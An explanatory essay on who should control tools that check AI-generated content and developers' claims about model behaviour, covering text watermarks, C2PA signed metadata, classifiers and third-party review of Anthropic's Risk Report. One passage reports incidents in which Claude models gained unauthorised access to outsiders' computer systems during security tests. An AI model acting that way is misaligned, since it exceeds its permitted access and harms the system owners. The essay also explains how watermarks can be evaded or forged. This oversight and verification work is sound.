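# Who should control the tools that verify AI-generated content and claims about AI behaviour

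## What is checked, how the checks work, and what it means to control them

AI companies now mark much of what their models produce so that people can trace a text or picture back to the model that made it. They also publish claims about how safely their models behave. People outside the company need a way to check a mark or claim before relying on it, but in many cases only the company that built the model has the means to check.

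A newspaper editor receives an opinion piece from a stranger and suspects that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote it. If a recent version of Claude did write it, the choice of words carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers cannot see but a program called a detector can find. The detector needs a secret number, the watermark key, which Anthropic keeps. The editor can apply to use Anthropic's detector, which is in a private preview open to media organisations, fact-checkers and some others, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. If Anthropic turns the editor down, the editor cannot run the test.

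Two other checks put the editor in a different position. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from. A classifier guesses from a text's style whether a machine wrote it, without looking for a mark.

### Watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. Ordinarily the software uses a random number to choose between them, and a watermark changes where that number comes from.

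Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, designed a scheme of this kind while on leave at OpenAI in 2022. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes replacing the random draw with a pseudorandom one, "whose key is known only to OpenAI". OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor, as Aaronson later recounted in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Google DeepMind built a closely related scheme, SynthID-Text, and put it into its Gemini chatbot. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

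*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. The software feeds the last four tokens and the key into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. From that number, the seed, it computes a score of 0 or 1 for each possible next token. It then draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and a coin flip breaks ties. Each round uses a fresh set of scores. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, though the researchers mostly used thirty rounds. The winner becomes the next token, the four-token window moves along by one, and the process repeats with a new seed.

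To look for the mark, the detector recomputes the seed at each position in the text from the key and the four preceding tokens, then looks up the scores of the token at that position. Marked text has a higher average score than would be expected by chance. The detector needs the text and the key but not the model.

A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Give each token a single score, and take a text of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. If the writer did not use the key, each score is as good as a coin flip, so the text will contain about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose the detector counts 130. Then

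z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. Unmarked text gets that high about once in 90,000 times.

A modest watermark would also produce a count of about 130. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidate tokens and picks one that scores 1 if either does. When the two tokens differ, the chance that at least one scores 1 is three quarters. When the model has only one sensible continuation, both draws give the same token and the chance stays at one half. A text in which the draws differed at 120 of the 200 positions would average 120 × ¾ + 80 × ½ = 130 ones.

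This is why watermarks work badly on text that leaves the model little choice. After "2 + 2 =", the tournament has no real alternatives to choose from, and the same is true of much computer code and of quotations from memory. Length matters just as much. About one unmarked text in eight would have at least 13 ones out of 20 by chance, but far fewer would have at least 130 out of 200, even though the proportion is the same.

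Someone has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tested a related scheme and set the threshold at z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches at a count of about 128. In theory, that gives a false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked) of 3 in 100,000. The marked texts had an average count of about 160, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%, which is a benchmark setting, and a working detector may well use a stricter one. An editor who receives 1,000 human-written submissions a year would wrongly suspect about ten writers a year at the 1% rate, and about one every thirty-odd years at the lower rate.

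Nobody without the key can run this test, because the zeros and ones are not in the text. The hash function produces them from the words and the key together. A different key gives different zeros and ones, and the marked text then scores about 100, like human writing. Google DeepMind has published the method in full, but knowing it doesn't help without the key. For the same reason, Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini, and Srinivasan (2024) concluded in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark. An editor who wanted to rule out every major model would need an answer from every major company.

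A developer could publish the watermark key so that any third party can run the detector, but anyone could then also see which words to change to evade it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who describe this public mode, calculate that an attacker who knows the rules can weaken the watermark up to twice as much with each altered token as one who doesn't.

A clear detection shows that Claude probably helped produce the text, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. This is right about translation, since Claude chooses every word, and an article that a reporter wrote in Polish would be marked in its English version. The worry looks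 overdone for proofreading, because a few corrected commas can carry almost none of the watermark. A negative result is even less informative, since the text may be too short, come from another company's model, or have gone through a paraphrasing tool.

Alternatively, a developer could avoid most of the statistics by storing everything its model writes and searching the archive on request. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement, but worried that answers about one text could reveal how other people had been using the model. The developer would also have even more to guard, and the editor would still have to ask the developer to check a text.

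### Signed metadata

Anyone can check a file without knowing a secret. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), uses a pair of keys. When Claude produces a picture, software computes a hash of the file's contents, puts it in a short record with statements about where the file came from, and signs the record with a private key. The signer publishes the matching public key. To check the file, a person recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test the signature. The hashes won't match if even one pixel has changed, and the signature will fail if someone without the private key wrote the record.

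The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the signer can safely publish it. Anthropic therefore offers a free tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which runs in the user's browser and never uploads the file. Other companies' C2PA software can read the same record. The user still has to trust that the signing key belongs to the named company, which the software checks by looking up the signer on a trust list. SynthID-Text uses the same key to write and detect its watermark, so a company that published the key would let anyone forge the mark. Researchers have proposed watermarks that anyone can detect, as course notes from MIT mention, but Gemini and Claude don't use them.

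Taking a screenshot removes the note, and re-saving or converting the file can remove it too. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the picture is truthful. None of this helps the editor with the opinion piece, because words pasted into an email have no file to hold the note, and Anthropic's free tool does not check text.

### Classifiers

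A classifier needs nothing from the model's developer. A firm such as Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, collects human and machine writing and trains a program to tell them apart by patterns in the text. Anthropic's own examples of such patterns include frequent use of the word "quietly". The editor can buy access immediately, and the classifier may catch text from models that don't watermark their output.

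The classifier result that the editor pays for is harder to interpret than a watermark result. A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated from the coin-flip arithmetic, at least in theory, but a classifier's has to be measured in a validation study (a test on samples whose true answer is known), and the measured rate applies to writing like those samples. Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and that they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. They also expect the differences between human and machine writing to shrink as models improve, so vendors have to keep retraining their classifiers. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate would be low enough for use in education.

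The detectors that anyone can buy give the least certain answer about whether AI wrote a text. An editor deciding whether to accuse a contributor of using AI would also want a watermark test, at least as a second opinion, because its odds of error can be calculated. But running that test requires a secret key.

### Claims about behaviour

A behaviour claim is a developer's statement about what its model does or will not do. Some are narrow, such as the claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request, and an outsider can test those by making the request many times. The important ones are broader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through eight numbered claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong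 covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". It rests on four further claims, about earlier models, experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of its own alignment tests. Later claims depend on how well the company monitors its staff's use of the models.

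A checker has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because no key or formula can show whether the conclusion is right. Most of that evidence is inside the company.

A checker needs access to the model, but access alone provides limited evidence. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested it through an API, which lets outside software send the model tasks and read its answers. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR's judgement that it was roughly in line with the existing trend drew partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. Testing from outside could show what the model was able to do, but METR needed harder tasks or inside information to establish what it could not do.

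Logs matter because a model may misbehave where nobody is watching. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing further of similar or worse severity. The prospect of outside review seems to have helped even before the review began. But nobody can repeat the larger search without the logs, and a sceptic might want someone other than Claude to do the second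 pass.

A checker will also want to see the results of the company's internal tests, including those left out of the public report, and to talk to the staff who ran the tests, because they know which experiments they abandoned and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, lists ["deep, secure, and timely access to information and resources"] among the requirements for an audit.

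### Five powers

Control over a check can be split among several parties. Wang (2025), in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, writes a detector as Detect(k, y), a procedure that takes a key k and a text y and returns 1 or 0. One party could supply the key, another could supply the text, a third could run the program, and a fourth could receive the result. Five powers are worth distinguishing.

- Holding the key, or having access to the model. Whoever holds a watermark key can test any text in private and can also forge the mark. For behaviour claims the counterpart is access to the model and to the records around it.

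- Running the test. The key holder can do this for others through an API that takes in a text and sends back a result, so that the key stays secret. The price is that the editor must show the company an unpublished article.

- Choosing who may ask. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a secret-key detector open to everyone would need monitoring, since an attacker could submit slight variations of one text until the mark disappeared. Somebody therefore has to admit some people and refuse others.

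- Measuring the error rates. The coin-flip arithmetic can fail. If "Obama" happens to score 1 after "Barack", a human writer who repeats the name collects the same point each time, unless the detector counts repeated phrases only once. Finding such faults takes a great many texts of known origin: at a rate of 3 in 100,000, a tester would need about 100,000 human texts to expect even three errors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw no false positives in their tabulated runs of about 500 texts, a result that a true rate of 0.6% could also produce. Whoever rations access to a detector thus also decides whether anyone else can measure how often it errs. For behaviour claims, a comparable exercise would be to train a model with a known fault and see whether the company's tests find it.

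- Publishing the results. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's argument for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. Two weeks later, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Even an unused veto matters to readers, because a review that a company blocks never appears and nobody can count it.

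Different parties already hold these powers for different checks. With signed metadata, the AI developer keeps the signing key and anyone can do the rest. With a classifier, the vendor holds the program and the AI developer has no say. With Claude's text watermark, Anthropic holds the key, runs the detector and decides who can use it, within limits set by EU rules.

There are four main views on who should hold these powers. The first is that developers should keep them, because a widely available detector helps people remove or forge the marks, and open access to models and logs carries its own risks. The second is that anyone should be able to check, because when only a mark's maker can read it, everyone else has to take the maker's word. The third is that developers should keep the tools, but the law should determine whom they must give access to and on what terms. The fourth, closest to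 the approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is that an independent body should have the key or access to the model, along with the right to run the checks and publish its findings.

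## The case for developers keeping the tools

As of December 2026, anyone can upload a picture to check it for the invisible watermark that Google and OpenAI put on their models' images. Checking a paragraph of text requires permission from the company whose model may have written it. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people therefore still have no way to test for Claude's watermark.

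Developers can argue that a leaked key would make a watermark worthless, and that teachers and employers with access to the tools would treat a weak result as proof of cheating. They can also argue that they understand their own systems best, that they are legally responsible for them, and that the technology is commercially valuable. For text, the strongest of these arguments is the risk of misread results, though it applies to approved organisations almost as much as to the public.

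### Who can check what

Anthropic opens its text detector to the media, fact-checkers, regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. It plans to widen access over time. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reports that in August the company told Business Insider it would release a free detection API so that anyone could check.

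OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the terms. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, add the mark by default only for users in the EU, but companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API can switch it on anywhere. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing any prompts. Anyone can use OpenAI's checking page for images and audio.

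In the same week, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Anyone who signs in can test an image, video or sound file for the watermark that Google shares with OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao. Google limits the number of checks per day, bans bulk checking by software, and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

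The public site does not accept text. Kohli's *SynthID Detector* (2025) introduced an early version for journalists and researchers, which Google intended to work on text as well. Google also has a Content Detection API, which businesses can build into their own software. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* says the API accepts only images and is in preview for partners such as Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, with early access for others who register.

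So these companies don't object to public checking in principle. They treat text differently because it is much harder to check. A detector has a huge number of pixels to work with in a photograph but only a few hundred words in a short essay, and people routinely reword, translate and cut text before they use it.

### Leaked keys

Anyone who held a developer's watermark key could put the mark on text the model didn't write or remove it from text it did. The developer could switch to a new key once it discovered the leak, but nobody could rely on the old one again. A reporter who had passed off Claude's work as original could claim that someone had forged the mark, and someone might really forge it on an honest reporter's work. A study for the European Commission (2026) treats resistance to forgery as a basic requirement, defining a marking technique's reliability partly by how difficult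 the mark is to learn and forge.

This is a good reason to let very few people hold the key, but a weaker reason to restrict who can submit a text, because a person who submits one sees only the answer. Unlimited queries would help an attacker, but a developer can cap them. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. Google evidently thinks that sign-ins and daily limits protect its image, video and audio checks well enough. A text detector might need tighter limits, but it's hard to see why it would need a closed list of users.

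The argument is stronger for claims about AI behaviour. A checker who examines a model closely may need access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Usage records may contain private conversations. A daily limit can't protect the weights or the records, though the developer could still give a few vetted people access while keeping the material on its own computers.

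### Weak results and false accusations

According to Rijo, OpenAI gives "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the text detector off the public web. OpenAI has also published enough figures for outsiders to judge that risk. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, where writers have plenty of choice between words. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics.

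Editing had a much larger effect than length. OpenAI took 400-token texts and replaced some of the words with synonyms, as 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports. The detector caught 92% of the texts before any changes, 66% after OpenAI had replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after it had replaced a quarter. (The starting figure is lower than the 95% for psychology, so this test probably used a different mix of texts.)

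How far a teacher can trust a flag depends on how many of the texts carry the watermark, as well as on the detection rate. Suppose a university runs 1,000 short answers of 200 tokens each through the detector, and 100 of them carry OpenAI's watermark. The detector catches about 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900, so about 80 of the 89 flags, or 90%, are right.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 answers carry the mark. The detector catches about 8 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so only about 8 of 18 flags are right. A student whose answer the detector has flagged is more likely than not to have handed in unmarked work. In general,

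share of flags that are right = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

where *m* is the share of texts that carry the mark, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate.

Editing makes watermarked text harder to detect. If 10 students out of 1,000 hand in watermarked texts of 400 tokens after changing a quarter of the words, the detector catches about 2 of them and still wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990.

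OpenAI released a public classifier for AI-written text in January 2023. It withdrew the tool later that year because, as Digital Trends recalled, the classifier missed too much AI-written text and flagged too much human writing. OpenAI therefore has reason to be careful about releasing a second public tool.

But these numbers are a weaker argument for a list of approved users, because an approved university faces the same 8 in 18 chance as a member of the public. Approval reduces the risk only if it selects users who understand the odds or who submit only texts they already have reason to suspect, which raises *m*. An editor checking one doubtful article meets that second condition, but a university that screens every essay does not. Anthropic's list includes educational organisations, where false accusations are a particular worry, and Anthropic has not given them the error rates they would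 need to calculate their risk.

Developers could also explain results better. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, told 樊 that a watermark can serve as a lead in tracing where a text came from but cannot show how much of it AI wrote. The FAQ on Google's public site similarly recommends collecting more than one piece of evidence before making a decision. Some people will ignore such warnings, but so will some approved users.

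A more accurate detector would help more than either warnings or approval. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company Mistral published on 2 December 2026, reports that its detector found 91–95% of marked responses of 256 tokens at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. If 10 of 1,000 texts were marked, a detector at the lower end of that range would flag about 9 of them correctly and about 1 unmarked text wrongly. Mistral ran these tests itself on unedited output from its own models, and the detector would do worse on edited text. But if other developers can get close to these figures, the argument from false accusations will be much weaker for texts of a page or more. Missed watermarks would still be a problem, though they would not get innocent students into trouble.

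### Knowledge and responsibility

Whoever runs a detector has to know which texts could have carried a watermark. Anthropic lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words. Failing to find a watermark therefore means less if the text might have come from one of these models. Anthropic's staff will know about such gaps before anyone else, and can adjust the detector when they change a model. But another competent operator can use the list once Anthropic has published it.

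Knowing the model best also doesn't guarantee the best detector. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, University of Pennsylvania statisticians Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) worked only from OpenAI's technical report. They considered a text of *n* tokens in which a share of about *n*^(−*p*) still carries the watermark after editing, so a larger *p* means heavier editing. They let the model's uncertainty about each next word shrink in proportion to *n*^(−*q*), so a larger *q* means text with less choice between words.

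In the basic version of textGrain, a long enough text is detectable if

*p* + *q* < ½

and no test can work if the sum is above ½. For the scheme that Aaronson designed at OpenAI in 2022, the condition is

2*p* + *q* < 1

Both schemes tolerate editing up to *p* = ½ when *q* is 0, but when *q* is 0.4, textGrain tolerates it only up to *p* = 0.1 and Aaronson's scheme up to *p* = 0.3. So when text leaves few free choices, editing removes OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, more easily than its old one, Aaronson's scheme.

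Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also found that the test proposed in OpenAI's report, which adds up a score for each token, can be improved. As texts get longer, the share of watermarks it misses falls more slowly than it would with the best possible test. They designed another test that uses the same scores and achieves the fastest possible fall. These are mathematical results about long texts, and they did not run the detector that OpenAI uses. In a more practical comparison, Mistral ran its own detector and TextSeal's official detector on the same texts marked with TextSeal, a competing watermark, and its own detector found more of the marked responses.

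The argument from legal responsibility is fairly narrow. EU law makes the provider of an AI system responsible for marking its output, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. That responsibility gives the provider a strong claim to design the watermark and hold the key, but a weaker claim to choose who can test a text, since a university that punishes a student over a false flag is making its own decision.

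### Commercial value

The companies' behaviour weakens the argument that their watermarking methods are too valuable to share. Google released its text method as open source in 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024), and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. Mistral has published its method along with computer-checked proofs of its guarantees. In each case the secret is the key, which is just a number with no commercial value apart from the texts it marks.

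A detection service may have commercial value, and Google is building one for its cloud customers. Developers have the strongest commercial case for keeping their unpublished tests and the inner workings of their models secret, since a rival could learn a lot from either. Makers of forensic software have argued in court for similar secrecy.

### What a developer gains from a weak detector

A company that controls a detector can also choose not to release it. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark and held it back. Willison (2024) quotes a passage about two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and almost three in ten said they would use ChatGPT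 less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor didn't.

OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said it had put tools for images and sound first because people widely consider those media riskier. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI was also concerned that the text watermark would be "trivial" to get round and might unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. It also worried that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations across a very large number of texts.

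These were real weaknesses, and the 2026 figures suggest that OpenAI described them honestly. But textGrain has most of the same weaknesses, and OpenAI released it anyway. EU law had changed in between, and OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in the EU. The company says this gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", which may well be true. Limiting the default to the EU is also what one would expect from a company that still thinks watermarks put users off.

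The worry that watermarks will drive customers to competitors remains. When Anthropic announced its watermark, TechRadar ran the headline *‘I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'*. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. An American who dislikes watermarks can switch to ChatGPT.

Companies sometimes adopt safeguards that nobody has forced on them. Google, for example, put a text watermark into Gemini in 2024, before the EU's marking rules applied. But few customers leave over a watermark that hardly anyone outside the company can read, because it rarely gets them caught using AI.

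A developer can also weaken a watermark without withholding it. The designers of textGrain built in an explicit control over its strength, based on entropy, which measures how open a choice is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible next words. 樊 relays Li's example of a sentence about today's weather that the model is equally likely to finish with "warm" or "cold". That choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Some keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and others lower it to 30%, so the two words remain equally likely on average. Once the key is fixed, however, the entropy falls to

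−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

and the watermark has used up about 12% of the model's freedom to choose. In Aaronson's scheme the key and the preceding words settle the choice completely, which makes the mark easier to find but tends to give the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt.

textGrain's "entropy budget" caps the share of this freedom that the watermark can use. A lower budget gives users more varied answers and gives the detector less to find. A company that cared only about the quality of its product might choose a low budget, and so might a company that preferred its customers not to get caught. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart without running the detector on a large number of texts.

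The Next Web reported that Bill Gurley, an investor, objected in August that if only Anthropic can read its watermark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". "Prosecutor" is too harsh, because the editor or university decides whether to pursue a case, but "judge" is closer to the truth. A person who disputes a result can answer the company's word only with the error rates that the company chooses to publish.

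OpenAI has published textGrain figures for certain lengths, subjects and edits. Google's researchers tested their text watermark in a 2024 paper by Dathathri and colleagues, but those results don't establish how well a detector for Gemini's text performs today. For images, they reported in 2025 that a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked files at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even under the worst alterations they tried. Rijo notes that this figure comes from Google's own tests and that the material on the public detector contains no accuracy rates. Anthropic's two public explanations of Claude's watermark include neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. The Next Web reports that Ars Technica asked the company about such testing in August and received a statement that didn't answer the question.

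No outsider appears to have published a measurement of any of these companies' working text detectors. Mistral compared its method with SynthID-Text and textGrain, but on its own models and without the other companies' keys. Even Google's public detector is hard to test thoroughly, because measuring a low false positive rate takes thousands of unmarked files and Google's terms prohibit sending them in bulk.

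Some failures are easier to find than others. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed cropped pictures from Meta's own image model. A company that wanted to keep its key but convince outsiders of its error rates could let a few of them run many thousands of texts of known origin through the detector. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept applications from researchers, so independent figures may follow if the terms of access let those researchers test on that scale and publish the results.

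## The case for letting anyone check

A developer that let researchers measure its detector's error rates would still choose which researchers got access. Those chosen rarely include the people who most need an answer, such as students whose universities have flagged their essays and patients who wonder whether software wrote the summary of their medical records.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not leaving the watermark test to the developer. A patient may not want to send a medical record to an AI company for checking. And if someone sues the company over a harmful text, the court can hardly rely on the company to report whether the text carries its watermark. If the test is public, both sides can run it and neither has to trust the other.

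Public tests also make it easier to find faults. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) ran an open-source version of SynthID-Text on one of Google's open models. The detector found the watermark in four of five original answers, but in none of the five after another model had paraphrased or summarised them. Five prompts are too few to establish an error rate, but anyone can repeat the test with 5,000, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with the key that marks Claude's text.

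The case is weaker for broad claims about AI behaviour, because a developer can't publish the logs behind them without exposing its users' conversations.

### Checking a signed file

Anyone can already check signed metadata. The British government announced in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, that it was trying out C2PA records on some of its own content. Suppose an editor receives a picture with such a record. The editor's checking software, called a validator, goes through these steps:

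1. It checks the hash and the signature, taking the signer's public key from a certificate, a small file that says whose key it is.
2. It looks at who issued the certificate. This should be a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the owners of keys and signs their certificates with its own key. The validator follows these signatures up to an authority on C2PA's trust list.
3. It reads the time-stamp, if there is one. The signer's software can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed note of the time. As the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains, the validator can then confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, even if it has since expired.
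4. It may ask whether anyone has revoked the certificate, for example because a thief copied the private key.

Checking the hash and the signature is arithmetic, so everyone who does it gets the same answer. But anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a record in a newspaper's name, and the signature will still pass the check. The editor relies on the trust list to know that the signer is genuine, so whoever keeps the list has a lot of control over whose signatures count.

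### Who keeps the list

C2PA's steering committee governs the list and the conformance programme that admits products to the system, while a task force runs the programme. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) describes this arrangement in its summary of a talk by Scott Perry, who helped design it. The project's Linux Foundation charter allows only steering members to sit on the committee. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition, so companies that make signing products also help set the rules for them.

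A company that wants its camera or image generator to sign pictures applies to C2PA's conformance programme, signs a legal agreement and describes how the product creates and protects its keys. Successful products go on a public list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The company can then get a certificate from an authority on the trust list. DigiCert, one such authority, won't issue a certificate until the product is on C2PA's product list. Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's published policy can join the trust list, according to C2PA (2025).

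Applicants have largely vouched for themselves. Shortly before the launch in June 2025, Perry said that C2PA did not yet have a way to hold companies to the specification. Slides published by LF Decentralized Trust (2025) listed independent attestation for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) found that certification still relied mostly on companies' own reports, and that nobody examined how a product worked or read its source code.

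Removing a signer is harder. The usual way is to revoke its certificate, but C2PA lets validators skip checking for revocations, to protect users' privacy. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still reported the image's signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA could instead remove a certificate authority from its list, but that would also hurt every other company with a certificate from that authority.

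The same researchers found several other faults. The signed record doesn't refer to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the programme's highest security level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. But the researchers changed the GPS location in a Pixel 10 Pro picture, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning because the signature doesn't cover that part of the file. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

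These findings reflect badly on C2PA, but they support the argument that errors surface when many people can look. Because the specification and validators are public, an outside team could find the faults and show others how to reproduce them. Finding the faults did not guarantee that they would be fixed. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporated some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

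A trust list is also much easier to challenge than a secret key. Anyone can see who is on C2PA's list. Conforming validators must recognise it, but C2PA lets developers add other authorities for their own purposes. The news-standards body IPTC keeps a separate list of verified publishers, including the BBC and Agence France-Presse, and says that listing a publisher implies no judgement about its editorial position. Someone who distrusts C2PA can build a validator around a different list, though persuading the public to use it would be much harder.

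The most common objection to signed metadata is that it disappears when someone takes a screenshot or re-saves a file. One answer is to put a watermark in the picture as well. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) treats a watermark that leads back to a valid C2PA record as one of the two most reliable ways to check a file. The watermark survives the screenshot and points to a stored copy of the record. But somebody has to run the watermark reader and the store, which brings back some of the dependence that signed metadata was meant to avoid. An image watermark also doesn't help anyone check a paragraph pasted into an email.

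### Watermarks with a public key

Text needs a watermark that anyone can detect but only the developer can add. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) credits Fairoze and colleagues with the first scheme of this kind, which hides a digital signature in the choice of words.

The model first writes a short opening in the usual way, 16 characters long in one version. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the developer's private key, producing a 328-bit signature. It then scrambles the signature so that it looks random. The model writes another 16 characters, and the software hashes them to get a single bit. If that bit matches the first bit of the scrambled signature, the software keeps the 16 characters. Otherwise it discards them and the model tries again. Each attempt has about an even chance of matching, so a bit takes two attempts on average. This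 repeats for each bit until the text encodes the whole signature.

To check a text, anyone can recompute the hashes, unscramble the bits and use the public key to test whether they form a valid signature of the opening. Unmarked text will practically never contain a valid signature by accident, so this method would avoid the chance false positives that make ordinary watermark results hard to interpret.

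The main cost is length. At one bit for every 16 characters, the signature takes up

328 × 16 = 5,248 characters

or about 1,000 tokens, and the model has to write roughly twice as much as it keeps. It can also get stuck where it has little choice of words. Fairoze and colleagues use an error-correcting code to tolerate up to two such failures, which lengthens the signature to 360 bits.

Computing time is less of a problem. Detection took about a hundredth of a second when the software knew where the signature began. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, gave similar scores to marked and unmarked text from the same model.

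However, the watermark is very fragile. Each hash depends on all the text since the opening, so changing one word spoils the bits that follow. A long document can carry several signatures, but the scheme guarantees detection only if about 2,000 consecutive tokens, twice the length of a signed block, remain unchanged. A 400-token essay is too short to hold even one signature, whereas OpenAI's secret-key detector catches most unedited text of that length.

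The scheme's protection against forgery also has a gap. The signature covers only the opening, and anyone can compute the hashes. A forger could therefore copy a genuine opening and its signature, then get another model to write a different continuation that encodes the same bits. The security proof rules out only forgeries that share no 16-character passage with genuine output. Fairoze and colleagues say a developer can adapt the scheme to require a longer overlap, which anyone using it to settle accusations would want to do.

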